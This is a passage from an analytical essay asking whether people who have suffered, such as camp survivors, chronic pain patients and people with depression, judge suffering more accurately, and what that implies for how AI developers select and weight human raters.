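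In Medical Xpress' *Crossing the line* (2011), Loewenstein advised overcompensating by defining torture very broadly, and relying on reasoning instead of empathy. He would therefore correct the mistake with a rule, without including people in pain on the panel. Overcompensating is fairly safe for a law against torture, since nobody has a strong claim to be allowed to inflict something slightly milder. It would be riskier for a chatbot, because a reward model that exaggerated every harm would teach the chatbot to refuse many harmless requests. Developers would therefore need some idea of how large the underestimate is.

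### People who have come through a hardship

Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, later studied how people who have come through a hardship judge someone who fails to cope with the same one. Their result is less encouraging for anyone who expects survivors to be the most sympathetic judges.

Their first study involved 54 people who had signed up to plunge into icy water in March. All read about Pat, who wanted to take the plunge but gave up because he could not bear the cold. People who read this before their own plunge rated their compassion for Pat at 4.60 on a seven-point scale. Those who read it up to a week afterwards rated it at 3.54 and felt more contempt for him.

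The second group might just have learned that the water wasn't so bad. To check this, the researchers asked 135 students to judge an employee who had become too tired to finish a memory test. Some had spent 20 minutes on the same test a week earlier, some had just done so and were still tired, and some had never taken it. Those who had taken it a week earlier rated the employee's competence at 42 out of 100, those who were still tired at 54, and those who had never taken it at 47. If knowing what the test was like had made people harsher, the tired students should have been harsh too.

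Ruttan and colleagues think people can remember that an experience was distressing, and even that it was the worst of their lives, but can't feel that distress again. People also know that they got through it. Together, the faded feeling and this knowledge make the hardship look easier than it was, and other people's failures look less excusable.

The same order appeared among 227 people who read about an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and started selling drugs. People who were unemployed felt the most compassion for him (5.15), followed by people who had never been unemployed (4.78) and people who had found work again (4.36). This last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome. However, their own unemployment may have been easier than that of people who were still looking for work, so they could have remembered it accurately and misjudged only the man's.

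The harshness also appeared only when the person failed to cope with the hardship. In a study of 323 people, those who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for a bullied teenager who lashed out and injured several students. They judged him more favourably than others did when he put up with the bullying. When he lashed out from grief over a dead sibling, having been bullied made no clear difference.

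These effects were moderate, some only just reached statistical significance, and the same team ran all the studies. The harsher judgments were also not necessarily worse, since the teenager had hurt bystanders. But when the researchers asked 112 other people which teacher would punish him more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying. A developer who hires former sufferers, assuming they will be gentler with users who are failing to cope, could be making the same mistake.

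### Adversity and compassion

Some evidence also suggests that suffering makes people more compassionate. Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, asked 224 Americans about illness, violence, bereavement and other adversity in their lives. Those who had faced more severe adversity tended to describe themselves as more compassionate, with a correlation of 0.36. How often they had faced adversity did not predict compassion, and people whose troubles were more recent reported less empathy.

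Lim and DeSteno then tried to connect these answers with behaviour. In a laboratory, 51 students watched an actor who said he felt ill but agreed to stay for a tedious 45-minute task. Sixteen offered to do some of it for him. Students who felt more compassion in the moment worked for longer, and those who had been through worse adversity again described themselves as more compassionate (a correlation of 0.51).

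Neither study shows that adversity caused the compassion, because the researchers could not decide who would suffer. People who describe their past in strong terms may also describe their feelings that way. Lim and DeSteno's *Guilt Underlies Compassion Among Those Who Have Suffered Adversity* (2023) did find the link again in three later studies with 350 people. In the first, according to The Psychologist, 127 adults kept a diary of their emotions for three weeks, and guilt and compassion tended to rise and fall together. If guilt drives the effect, people who have suffered may be more eager to help others without knowing any better how bad others' suffering is.

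A more useful advantage for a developer would be a better sense of scale. People tend to feel less compassion when faced with mass suffering, but Lim and DeSteno (2019) reported in *Past Adversity Protects Against the Numeracy Bias in Compassion* that people who have been through adversity are less prone to this. Annotators with that experience might be better at comparing harm to one person with harm to thousands.

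The two lines of research conflict less than their titles suggest. The actor in Lim and DeSteno's experiment stayed and kept working on the task, and Ruttan and colleagues would also expect people who have been through a hardship to sympathise with someone who is coping with it. Ruttan and colleagues disagree with the popular view only about people who fail to cope. The samples were also very different from the people this question is mostly about. A cold plunge and a dull memory test are much milder than torture, and even Lim and DeSteno's more severe cases were people well enough to fill in a survey.

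### What ten out of ten means

Even people who agree about how much something hurts may give it different numbers. Pain scales usually define 10 as the worst pain imaginable, and what people can imagine depends partly on what they have felt.

Suppose we could measure pain directly, and a broken ankle measured 50 and a severe burn 200. Someone whose worst pain was the ankle might rate it 10. Someone who had suffered both injuries and rated the burn 10 might rate the ankle 2.5. A developer who averaged the two ankle ratings would get 6.25, and one who counted the burned person's rating twice would get 5. Giving extra weight to the person who had suffered more would lower the score for a broken ankle, even though both people had felt the same pain from it. The data would also show the same rating of 10 for the first person's ankle and the second person's burn.

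The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk, who faced the same problem in research on taste, has recommended asking people to match a sensation to something unrelated, such as the brightness of a light. A developer could also ask each person to compare only things they have felt.

In a 2021 survey by Mark Burish and colleagues, 1,604 people with cluster headache rated the pain of their attacks and of any other painful conditions they had experienced. Cluster headache causes attacks of severe pain around one eye, usually lasting between 15 minutes and three hours. The attacks averaged 9.7 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for childbirth, 7.0 for pancreatitis and 6.9 for kidney stones.

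A woman who has both given birth and had cluster headaches can compare the two pains from experience, unlike a woman who has only given birth or a neurologist who has experienced neither. This seems to be one of the strongest cases for deferring to experience. The respondents knew what the survey was about, and many would have wanted doctors to take their condition more seriously, which may have inflated their ratings, but a gap of two and a half points is large.

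The ratings don't show how much worse the attacks are than other pains, because the scale stops at 10 and nobody has established that its steps are equal. They also compare pains only with other pains, so a respondent who rates an attack above childbirth has not said how many good days would make up for the attack.

### How people remember pain

Burish's respondents were rating pain from memory, which is selective. In a 1996 study by the doctor Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination then often done with little sedation. Afterwards they rated the pain of the whole procedure, and their answers depended mostly on how much it had hurt at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The examinations took between 4 and 69 minutes, but patients who had long ones did not remember them as much worse.

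Suppose one patient has eight minutes of pain at level 6, and another has the same eight minutes followed by eight more at level 2. Multiplying pain level by minutes gives a total of 48 for the first patient and 64 for the second. But the average of the worst and final moments is 6 for the first patient and 4 for the second, so the second will probably remember less pain despite having had a third more.

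Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tried this on 682 patients. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a few minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients remembered the examination as less unpleasant than the others did.

Former sufferers may therefore recall how bad the worst moment was fairly well but their total pain poorly. To estimate the total, developers would need records that people made at the time.

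The sedative midazolam can stop patients from forming memories while leaving them able to feel. Reducing Suffering quotes a survey of doctors in southern Germany, 98% of whom believed that patients on the drug felt pain during endoscopies and forgot it. Nearly half said that some patients screamed. These are the doctors' impressions, but if they are right, a patient who screamed during the procedure can later say honestly that it was fine.

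### When the person in agony and the later self disagree

In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia a month before they gave birth, during labour and a month afterwards. Before labour, they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, avoiding pain became more important to them, but a month after the birth they had returned to their earlier view. More extreme pain can produce a sharper conflict between judgments made during it and after it. A person may be willing to give up anything for relief, then later say the pain was worth going through.

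Tomasik favours the judgments people make while they are in pain. He thinks people can normally trade pain against other things, but that beyond some level of agony nothing can outweigh it for the person feeling it. If people say during an ordeal that it is worth it, he is inclined to believe them. He is more sceptical of people who say so in the abstract, or afterwards, when the pain is over and they are enjoying whatever they gained from it.

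The research on memory and empathy gaps partly supports him. People know less well what pain was like once it is over than while they are in it, and a gentle ending may mislead them. The patients on midazolam are the clearest case. If only the later judgment counted, their pain would not matter at all, which is very hard to believe.

But people in extreme pain can have an empathy gap too. Tomasik recalls a friend telling him that some emotional states seem to shut out the memory of others, and he sees some wisdom in this. If it is true, a man in agony may be as unable to appreciate his love for his children as a comfortable man is to appreciate agony. When he says that nothing could be worth the pain, it may be because he can't think of anything else.

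Tomasik illustrates pain that nobody can withstand by quoting the scene from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which O'Brien threatens Winston with rats. Later in the scene, Winston begs O'Brien to do it to Julia, the woman he loves, instead. His terror is real, and he knows more about it than any reader does. Yet nobody would conclude that it is better for Julia to face the rats. Even someone who cared only about reducing suffering would see no improvement, since she would suffer as much as he would. What a person would do to escape pain shows how strongly it drives them, which is good evidence of how bad it feels but much weaker evidence of how it compares with everything they would sacrifice.

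A person in agony knows the pain best but may be unable to compare it with goods that the pain has driven from their mind. After the pain ends, they can think about those goods again but have lost some of their knowledge of the pain. A developer who gave either judgment full authority would be relying on someone who knows only the pain or only the goods well.

Vinding concedes that a person in a moment of bliss might judge that it outweighs any suffering, which would contradict the judgment made in agony, although he doubts that such bliss exists. He resolves the conflict by siding with whoever is worst off. If a sufferer judges, even briefly, that nothing could outweigh their suffering, he argues that preventing such moments should take priority over everything else. He compares this to a roller coaster that two children must either both ride or both skip. If one would love it and the other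 would find it very unpleasant, most people would let them skip it.

The example is persuasive about two children, but less so when the same child bears the pain and gets the benefit. Parents who hold a screaming toddler still for a vaccination don't decide whether it was worth it by the scream alone. Vinding would answer that a vaccination is nowhere near extreme suffering. But his principle applies even to judgments that last only a moment, so it would also cover a woman who thinks at the worst point of labour that nothing could be worth this, then changes her mind when she holds her baby. Giving that moment priority over all the happiness that followed seems wrong, and she would probably say so too.

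Like NICE's severity rule, his principle is about whom to help, not about who knows best. Someone could accept it and still think that people in agony are poor judges of what their lives contain.

Consent is a separate reason to listen to the person in pain. Knutsson and Vinding argue that it matters morally whether victims accept their suffering, even when they are too distressed to form a judgment. A man who screams at his torturers to stop has refused, whether or not he can compare his pain with the rest of his life. His refusal is a strong reason not to torture him for someone else's benefit. A patient's refusal during surgery is less decisive if the surgeon is trying to save his life and he agreed to the operation that morning.

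Vinding's best example is Dax Cowart. In 1973 a gas explosion burned two thirds of his skin. He asked for months to be allowed to die, but doctors treated him against his will for ten months, during which he tried several times to kill himself. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life a happy one, but he continued to say that the doctors should have let him die.

When he looked back, Cowart had known both the agony and the happiness, and pain no longer filled his mind, so his later testimony is better evidence than anything he said on the ward. But he was one man, and other burn patients may look back differently. He also made two claims, that the treatment wasn't worth it and that nobody had the right to force it on him. A patient who was glad to be alive could agree with the second.

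People with cluster headache are in a similar position to Cowart's, and there are many more of them. They go in and out of extreme pain, sometimes several times a day, and can think about the rest of their lives in the pain-free hours between attacks. A developer could ask them to record what an attack was like as soon as it ended, then reread the record on a good day and say how many ordinary days they would give up to avoid another. That answer should count for more than a guess from someone who has never had an attack. It should probably also count for more than what the same patient would agree to during an attack, when many patients can't sit still.

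## Survivors of the Nazi camps: who is left to testify

Dax Cowart survived his burns and so could look back on them, but most of the people the Nazis sent to Auschwitz did not survive. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived the camp, came to doubt that survivors could speak for those who died.

The Germans deported Levi in February 1944 with 650 Italian Jews. SS men picked 96 men and 29 women for forced labour and gassed everyone else on arrival, according to Macmillan's *Individuals in Society*. Four of the 45 people in Levi's railway wagon survived the war, and he called it "by far the most fortunate wagon" (The Marginalian, 2017).

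### Levi's reasons

In his last book, *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), Levi wrote, "We, the survivors, are not the true witnesses" (quoted by the critic Clive James in *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament*). Most of the prisoners who went through the worst of the camp died there. Before they died, many became so starved and exhausted that they hardly spoke or reacted to anything. Camp slang for a prisoner in this state was *Muselmann* (literally "Muslim"), and Levi called these prisoners the drowned.

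The survivors were also unusual prisoners. Many had an advantage, such as a trade the Germans needed, a job in the camp's administration or the discipline of a political movement. Levi's training got him a post in a chemical works. Prisoners like these were a small minority in the camps but, in Levi's words, "a potent majority among those who survived" (quoted in *To Survive Was to Lose the Right to Speak*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

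The same advantages made people better observers. Levi thought a witness needed some detachment and energy, which a starving man doesn't have, and several of the most detailed histories of the camps came from prisoners who had worked in the camp offices. The Germans also periodically killed the special squads, the prisoners they forced to work at the gas chambers, to get rid of witnesses. Some squad members buried manuscripts near the crematoria, and people dug up a few after the war, so we have some testimony from those who died. But the squads were better fed than most prisoners, so we can't learn from their manuscripts what starving to death was like.

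Survivors may have differed in character from those who died. *Primo Levi's grey zone*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, reports that some former deportees Levi knew believed they had lived because of their virtue. Levi did not believe this of himself, and the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who also survived Auschwitz, wrote in *Experiences in a Concentration Camp* that "the best of us did not return". If prisoners who shared their bread died sooner, survivors as a group would be somewhat more self-protective than the people they were deported with. But neither man could measure this, and guilt may have influenced what they thought. Levi said in 1980 that he knew his guilt was unjustified but could not get rid of it.

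Levi still thought survivors should speak. *Of Nakedness and Clothing* (Miglianti, 2022) discusses a passage from his earlier book *The Truce*, in which he wrote that no one could grasp the incurable nature of the offence better than survivors could. The two claims are compatible if survivors know more than outsiders and less than the dead. *Jean Améry, the dislocated witness* (Ribó Labastida, 2009) explains that Levi saw part of survivors' job as telling other people's stories, about things they had watched from close by but not gone through themselves. His argument therefore gives a developer a reason not to treat the survivors' average view as the average view of the victims, but no reason to prefer the judgments of people who were never in a camp.

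### Agamben and his critics

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben (2000) built a larger argument on Levi's remark in *Remnants of Auschwitz*. He argued that testimony has a gap at its centre, because survivors bear witness to something nobody can bear witness to. For him the complete witness is the *Muselmann*, who cannot speak, and an ethics that takes Auschwitz seriously has to start from that figure.

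Bernstein (2002), in *Review of Remnants of Auschwitz*, found this "more suggestive than persuasive", because Agamben never says what the new ethics is. Ribó Labastida makes the more basic objection that Agamben turned Levi's claim that no survivor could give complete testimony into the claim that all testimony is impossible. That would leave survivors unable to establish that anything happened. Ribó Labastida also argues that the Holocaust was the sum of what happened to each person, rather than one event with an inside that only the dead knew, and that each survivor can therefore speak from inside their own part of it.

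That seems right about description. Someone else's death from starvation doesn't make a woman's account of her own hunger incomplete. But anyone who wants to know how bad the camps were overall has to add up what happened to everybody, and most of that information is missing.

Agamben's treatment of the survivors he relied on is also worrying. Geddes lists passages in which he says that survivors "agree" or are "unanimous", which makes a varied group sound like one authority. Yet he dismissed Levi's reflections on the shame of surviving as "puerile". Guenther (2011) complains in *Resisting Agamben* that he ends up treating the philosopher Martin Heidegger as a better authority on shame in the Holocaust than Levi. She adds that he stretched Levi's idea of the "grey zone", which described prisoners who helped to run the camp, until it blurred the difference between victims and torturers, a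 difference Levi had insisted on. A developer could easily make the same mistake by quoting survivors where they support the company's policy and explaining them away where they don't.

Agamben's book ends with statements from people who had been *Muselmänner* and recovered, taken from a study by Zdzisław Ryn and Stanisław Kłodziński. So a few of the people Levi thought lost did come back and talk. They are probably the best witnesses to that state, though unlike those who died in it, they recovered.

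### What Levi, Améry and Frankl concluded

Jean Améry, an Austrian writer born Hans Mayer, joined the resistance in Belgium. The Gestapo tortured him before sending him to Auschwitz, where he and Levi seem to have lived in the same hut. He, Levi and Frankl agree on a good deal. Levi and Frankl both describe guards taking the prisoners' clothes and shaving off their hair, and Améry describes how torture turned him into nothing but a body. None of the three treated survival as a sign of merit. Frankl attributed it to lucky chances or miracles. Améry denied that the camps had made prisoners better or more ethically mature, as his translators note in their introduction to *Radical Humanism* (Indiana University Press).

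They disagreed about what should follow. Levi said that he never acted as a judge and that judging was up to his readers. He saw his job as giving them the evidence and warning them that it could happen again.

Améry thought victims were entitled to judge and to go on resenting. He published his essays on the camps in 1966, when West Germany was prosperous and many former Nazis were respectable again. Feller (2023), in *Revolt against Time*, finds three targets in his resentment: the perpetrators, a society that wanted to move on, and time itself, which favored the perpetrators. Améry imagined a Germany that would reject everything it had achieved under the Nazis, even the motorways. He knew it was absurd to want time to run backwards, but he wanted the criminals to face the immorality of what they had done, as if they too wished they could undo it.

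Friedrich Nietzsche treated resentment as the morality of the weak. Günter (2025), in *Jean Amérys Ressentiments*, defends Améry's resentment as a legitimate refusal to let officials take victims' history away from them with talk of "overcoming" the past. Améry seems right that a crime doesn't become less wrong with time. But people who were never tortured can see this too, so the argument doesn't need his authority as a victim. His experience is better evidence of what it was like to watch his persecutors return to ordinary life.

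Frankl's advice was nearly the opposite. He wrote that "suffering ceases to be suffering at the moment it finds a meaning", and that people who can't change their situation can still choose their attitude to it. *‘Total pain’* describes how he applied this to incurable illness and influenced Cicely Saunders, who founded the modern hospice movement. Levi also believed that no human experience is without meaning, but he seems to have meant that people could learn something from the camps. That is a much weaker claim than saying that meaning could end a prisoner's suffering.

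Levi and Améry were critical of each other's positions. Améry called Levi a "forgiver", and Levi thought Améry's severity had left him unable to find joy in life.

The men's different lives before the camps probably explain part of the disagreement. Frankl had been writing about the search for meaning before his deportation. According to *Searching for Meaning in Chaos*, he found a page of a Jewish prayer book in a dead man's coat in Auschwitz, and later described it as a challenge to practise what he had preached. The camps may have strengthened his theory, but they weren't its source. Ribó Labastida makes a similar point about Levi and Améry. Levi still felt at home in his own language and culture, and would have given up his day's soup to remember how some lines of Dante fitted together. Améry had already lost his country, and German had become the language of his guards, and reciting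 Hölderlin to himself had no effect on him.

Levi and Améry disagree even about some of what it was like to be in the camp, though both accounts may be accurate. Levi wrote that he was so busy finding bread and fixing his boots that he had almost no time to think about death, and he noted that Améry remembered this differently.

Giving priority to whoever suffered most would not settle the disagreement between the two men. The Gestapo hung Améry by his arms until his shoulders came out of their sockets, so by some measures he suffered more. That is a reason to believe him about torture, but it seems a strange reason to adopt his view of how Germany should treat its past. Ribó Labastida thinks it would be absurd to grade the two men's suffering at all.

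Suppose a chatbot's user writes that he can't stop hating the man who tortured him. Frankl would probably want the chatbot to help the user find some purpose in what he went through. Améry would object to any reply that treated the hatred as a symptom, and Levi might want the chatbot to let the user tell his story without judging him. If the three rated possible replies, averaging their ratings could favour a vague one that none of them liked. But all three might reject a reply that praised the user for being strong enough to survive. A developer would learn more by asking such a panel what is wrong with a reply than by asking for a single score.

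### Missing witnesses and averages

We can put Levi's point about the drowned into numbers. Suppose 100 people go through an ordeal. It breaks 50 of them, who judge that nothing could outweigh what they suffered. The other 50 recover and disagree. If 10% of the broken and 60% of the recovered speak about it, we hear from 5 broken people and 30 recovered ones. About 14% of the speakers then hold a view that half of the group holds.

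This is selection bias, and giving survivors special weight does not remove it. If a developer counts each of the 35 speakers five times when combining their views with the general public's, the speakers who recovered still outnumber those who were left broken by six to one, so most of the added weight goes to people who came through it well.

The standard statistical correction is to divide each speaker's vote by that person's chance of speaking. Each broken speaker then counts ten times (1 ÷ 0.1) and each recovered speaker 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6). The two groups now total 50 each, so the estimate returns to the correct 50%. Broken speakers count for more only because each one stands in for nine others who said nothing. The correction doesn't assume that they judge better, and despair may well make some of them judge worse.

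To use this method, the developer has to know how likely people in each group are to speak, and for most ordeals nobody knows that. The method also works only if the silent people in each group think like the ones who speak. If the five broken speakers came forward because they were starting to recover, the developer would be multiplying by ten the views of people who don't represent the silent ones. The result is also fragile, since the estimate would move from 50% to 40% if one of those five changed their mind.

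Weighting fails completely for people who had no chance of speaking. Suppose 20 of the 50 broken people died, and five of the 30 who lived speak. Each of the 30 had a one in six chance of speaking, so each speaker counts six times, and the five together count for 30. The corrected estimate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It looks complete but leaves out the 20 who died. Because none of them can speak, there is no testimony to multiply, and no weight can bring them into the estimate.

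The developer can at least work out how much the dead could change the result. The share of the 100 people who held the view is between 30%, if none of the 20 dead would have shared it, and 50%, if all of them would have. That range is still useful, but the same calculation is almost useless for Levi's wagon. Even if all four survivors had agreed on something, anywhere from 9% to 100% of the 45 passengers might have held the same view.

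*The long-term health consequences of genocide* sets out a checklist for studies of survivors. It recommends random samples, or weighting where random sampling is impossible, but notes that no sample of survivors will represent everyone who was exposed to genocide.

### Who gets heard among the living

Survivors also have to be willing to talk. Levi started writing while he was still in the camp, but for two decades Améry found the subject too painful to write about. Frankl reports that former prisoners often said they disliked talking about their experiences. Someone collecting testimony in 1950 would have heard from Levi but not Améry, and would have had no way of knowing that resentment was missing from the results.

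Survivors who testify also need people to listen. In Auschwitz, Levi kept dreaming that he was at home telling his story while his family talked about other things and his sister got up and left. French publishers avoided him for many years, and The New York Review of Books describes him as having been "partially inaudible". An AI developer who trains a model on published memoirs is relying on what publishers like these chose to print.

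Language and health also limit who can testify. Prisoners had to learn the camp's language to survive, as the Primo Levi Center's *Lagersprache* explains, so language affected who lived as well as who testified. Researchers add further restrictions. *Factors associated with posttraumatic stress disorder and depression in war-survivors*, a study of people displaced in Croatia, accepted only those between 18 and 65 who could read, had never had a psychotic illness and consented in writing. The researchers found participants by asking people in the community to list friends and acquaintances who had been through particular events. These choices are understandable, but together they exclude the old, the illiterate, anyone the war had driven into psychosis and anyone with no friends or acquaintances left to name them.

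The survivors who attended the social clubs of Amcha, an Israeli support organisation, had an average age of 89 in 2020, according to *Life review therapy for holocaust survivors (LRT-HS)*. Someone that age was about 14 when the war ended. So the testimony people can still collect is mostly about childhood under the Nazis, and the accounts of people who were adults at the time are limited to what they have already left behind.

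It is fair to assume that the dead of Auschwitz suffered worse than the survivors we hear from, but later selection can leave out people who suffered less. The Amcha trial planned to admit only survivors with symptoms of a disorder such as depression, post-traumatic stress or prolonged grief. This is sensible for testing a therapy, but it would make survivors in general look more troubled than they are. By contrast, *Transgenerational transmission of trauma and resilience* recruited 15 children of Holocaust survivors, starting from a Jewish institution in Brazil, and avoided patients of mental health services. The participants were doing well at work and at home.

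In the example of 100 people, suppose a developer recruits through a trauma clinic and reaches 40% of the broken but only 10% of the recovered. The developer then hears from 20 broken people and five recovered ones, so 80% of the speakers hold a view that only half the group holds. A developer who gave the broken even more weight in response to Levi would make this error worse.

Researchers often use advocacy groups to find people who have suffered, but this can distort a sample in two opposite directions. *Characteristics of the transgender community in Lebanon and barriers to proper healthcare* surveyed 48 people through a single organisation in Beirut. People often go to such organisations after violence, homelessness or a medical crisis, so the sample may include too many of them. It also misses isolated people who never contact an organisation, some of whom may be worse off than anyone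 in the sample. The researchers could not say which effect was larger.

A small random sample can help show how unrepresentative volunteers are. *Impact of Two Different Recruitment Procedures* compared 4,321 people who volunteered for a coronavirus study in three Polish cities with 1,167 picked at random. The volunteers were younger and more often women. The researchers concluded that nobody can predict how such differences will affect a survey's results, and they suggest adding a random component wherever possible. A developer could do this on a small scale, for example by drawing names at random from a list of former patients and comparing their answers with those of the volunteers, some of whom may have exaggerated their suffering to be included.

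Even then, some people on the list will refuse. *Oral health outcomes following early-life exposure to war-related hardship* used a survey of older Israelis, including Holocaust survivors. The survey started with 5,100 names drawn at random from health insurers' lists, but fewer people responded than expected, and another 4,250 had to be drawn. Adding names makes a sample larger but doesn't make it more representative of those who refused.

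### Speaking for the dead, infants and animals

Only others can speak for people who had no chance to speak for themselves, as Levi did for the drowned. A prisoner who shared a bunk with a dying man can say when the man stopped eating and when he stopped answering to his name. That is good first-hand evidence. But the prisoner can't say what dying was like for the man, and has no special knowledge of whether the man would have wanted revenge, forgiveness or something else.

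The dead may also have given survivors a mandate to testify. Bernstein's review opens with a line from the French writer Maurice Blanchot, who thought the last wish of everyone in the camps was that people should know what had happened. If so, survivors who testify are doing what the dead wanted, and others have a duty to listen. But wanting the world to know what happened doesn't mean wanting survivors to decide how it should respond. Améry and a "forgiver" could each resent or forgive on his own behalf, but their views don't also count as the views of those who died.

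Infants can't give anyone a mandate to speak for them, and the adults around them have sometimes been badly wrong. Into the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. In 1987 K. J. S. Anand and colleagues published a trial in which premature babies given a strong painkiller during heart surgery had a smaller hormonal stress response and fewer complications than babies who did not get it. The doctors who had withheld pain relief were experts who had seen many babies in surgery, so neither expertise nor closeness guarantees a good proxy. It took a physical measurement to correct them, just as the X-rays in Pierson's study corrected the radiologists' grades.

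Animals can sometimes show what they want by what they choose. In a study published in 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered chickens two kinds of feed, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate. This is strong evidence that lameness hurts. The birds' choices come close to describing their pain, but they don't show how many good days would make up for a lame one or whether anyone should be farming chickens.

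In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret wants animals to count directly in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. If the AI extrapolated only the wishes of its developer's chief executive, everyone else would matter only as much as the executive cared about them. Moret argues that Yudkowsky's version treats animals the same way, because they matter only as much as humans care about them. Moret points to factory farming as a reason not to rely on people's existing concern for animals to make the AI take account of them.

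In Moret's version, the AI would model the mind of every sentient being and work out what each would want if it could think better. It would include only beings that exist at the time. Otherwise the AI could create a huge number of easily pleased digital minds and let them outvote everyone else.

This would replace human spokespeople with the AI. Moret concedes that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. A squirrel that could reason like a philosopher might want things that no actual squirrel has ever wanted, and we couldn't check the AI's answer by asking a squirrel.

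Moret's argument is stronger as a claim about whose interests should count than as a claim about who knows most. A developer could accept the claim about interests without any extrapolation, by reserving some influence for animals and appointing people to use it, as a court appoints a guardian for a child. The guardians would have influence because of what the animals have at stake, not because of anything they had suffered themselves. A torture survivor would know more than most people about agony, but a vet who had spent years treating lame hens would probably be a better judge of what the hens were feeling.

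## Severe depression: judgments made in despair

Unlike the prisoners Levi called the drowned, most people with severe depression live to describe it. Their testimony is open to doubt because depression affects how people think as well as how they feel. Someone who says that life is unbearable and will never improve may be describing the illness accurately, but the illness may also have made them wrong about the future. A developer who gave such judgments extra weight could be training a system partly on beliefs caused by the illness.

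### Older patients before and after treatment

If depression distorts judgment, people's judgments should change when it lifts. In the 1990s, several teams tested this by asking older patients which life-sustaining treatments they would want, such as a ventilator or kidney dialysis. They asked once while the patients were depressed and again after treatment for depression.

Lee and Ganzini (1994), in *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, interviewed 50 depressed veterans over 65 and 50 who were not depressed. At the first interview, the depressed veterans wanted fewer treatments than the others if the prognosis was good, but about the same number if it was poor. Depression explained no more than 5% of the variation in choices. Within six months, 34 of the depressed veterans and 40 of the others answered the questions again. The depressed veterans'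 preferences had not changed significantly on average, even among those who had recovered. Their individual answers were less consistent than the others', but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Most of these veterans had mild or moderate depression. *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences for life-sustaining medical therapy* (Ganzini, Lee and colleagues, 1994) followed 43 psychiatric inpatients, 24 of whom were in remission when they left hospital. Most did not want more life-sustaining treatment than before, but 11 clearly did. On admission, those 11 had been more depressed and more hopeless than the rest, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

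In *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996) studied 22 patients in Australia, and the depression eased in 18 of them. For an illness with a good chance of recovery, the average number of treatments those 18 wanted, out of seven, then rose from 4.0 to 6.1. For an illness with an uncertain outcome, it rose from 2.3 to 3.4, which could be due to chance. Preferences also changed among the nine patients who had recovered from moderate depression, whereas Ganzini and colleagues had found a change only in severe cases.

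Hooper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. They waited about three months before asking again, compared with three and a half weeks in the American study. Most of their patients were women, while most of the American patients were men. The American researchers also counted a patient as changed only if they wanted at least three more treatments out of 14. I would add that Hooper and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of their patients might have changed their minds anyway. Depression doesn't always lead people to refuse treatment. Joanne Garrett led a survey of more than 2,500 older patients in which the depressed ones wanted more treatment than the others.

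Mild depression seems to be a poor reason to discount what someone wants, but severe depression combined with hopelessness is a good reason to ask again later. The evidence on moderate depression conflicts. Lee and Ganzini's first interviews and the Australian results both suggest that depression affects treatment choices most when the prognosis is good. When the prognosis is poor, a pessimist and an optimist may refuse the same treatments. A developer should therefore be more careful with a depressed annotator's view of a treatable condition than with their view of one with a poor prognosis.

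### People who survived a suicidal crisis

In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from killing themselves in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. After an average of more than 25 years, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. In 2002 David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people treated in hospital after harming themselves. After nine years or more, more than one in 20 had died by suicide, which is far above the rate in the general population, but the great majority had not.

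These figures are a strong reason to help people through a crisis, because most of those who get through one do not go on to die by suicide. They are weaker evidence that the person's judgment during the crisis was mistaken. Someone in a crisis might think that the pain is unbearable, that it will never end and that death would be better than living with it. Survival doesn't count against the first belief, because pain can be unbearable and then stop. Recovery does count against the second, but Seiden's death records can't show how many survivors recovered or were glad to be alive.

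Many survivors say they are glad they survived. Their testimony is better evidence, though it has the weaknesses of any later judgment about past pain, and it leaves out those who died. Those who died were not necessarily more certain than the survivors, since in many cases survival depends on chance and other people's help.

### Depressive realism

Some psychologists have argued that depressed people see certain things more accurately than other people do. If this were generally true, it would be a reason to give their judgments extra weight.

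The idea comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students could press a button or leave it alone, and a green light then came on or didn't. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had over the light. The correct answer is the chance of the light coming on after a press minus the chance of it coming on without one. If the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, the student has 50 points of control. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, the student has none.

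When a light came on often, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some control over it, even if the button they were given did nothing. Depressed students did not make this mistake. *The sad truth about depressive realism*, a critical review of such experiments, calls the mistake the outcome-density effect and notes that depressed people were described as "sadder but wiser" because they didn't show it.

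A person who always expects to have no control will be right whenever there is none, so to find out whether depressed people notice more, researchers also need to test them when they do have control. Alloy and Abramson did this and found that the depressed students were still accurate, but later results have been much weaker. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that depressed people were more realistic overall by 0.07 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen person without depression about 52% of the time.

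In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 248 online workers and 134 students. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among the students, symptoms made no difference. InsideHook adds that people dispute whether the study was close enough to the 1979 experiments to count as a direct replication.

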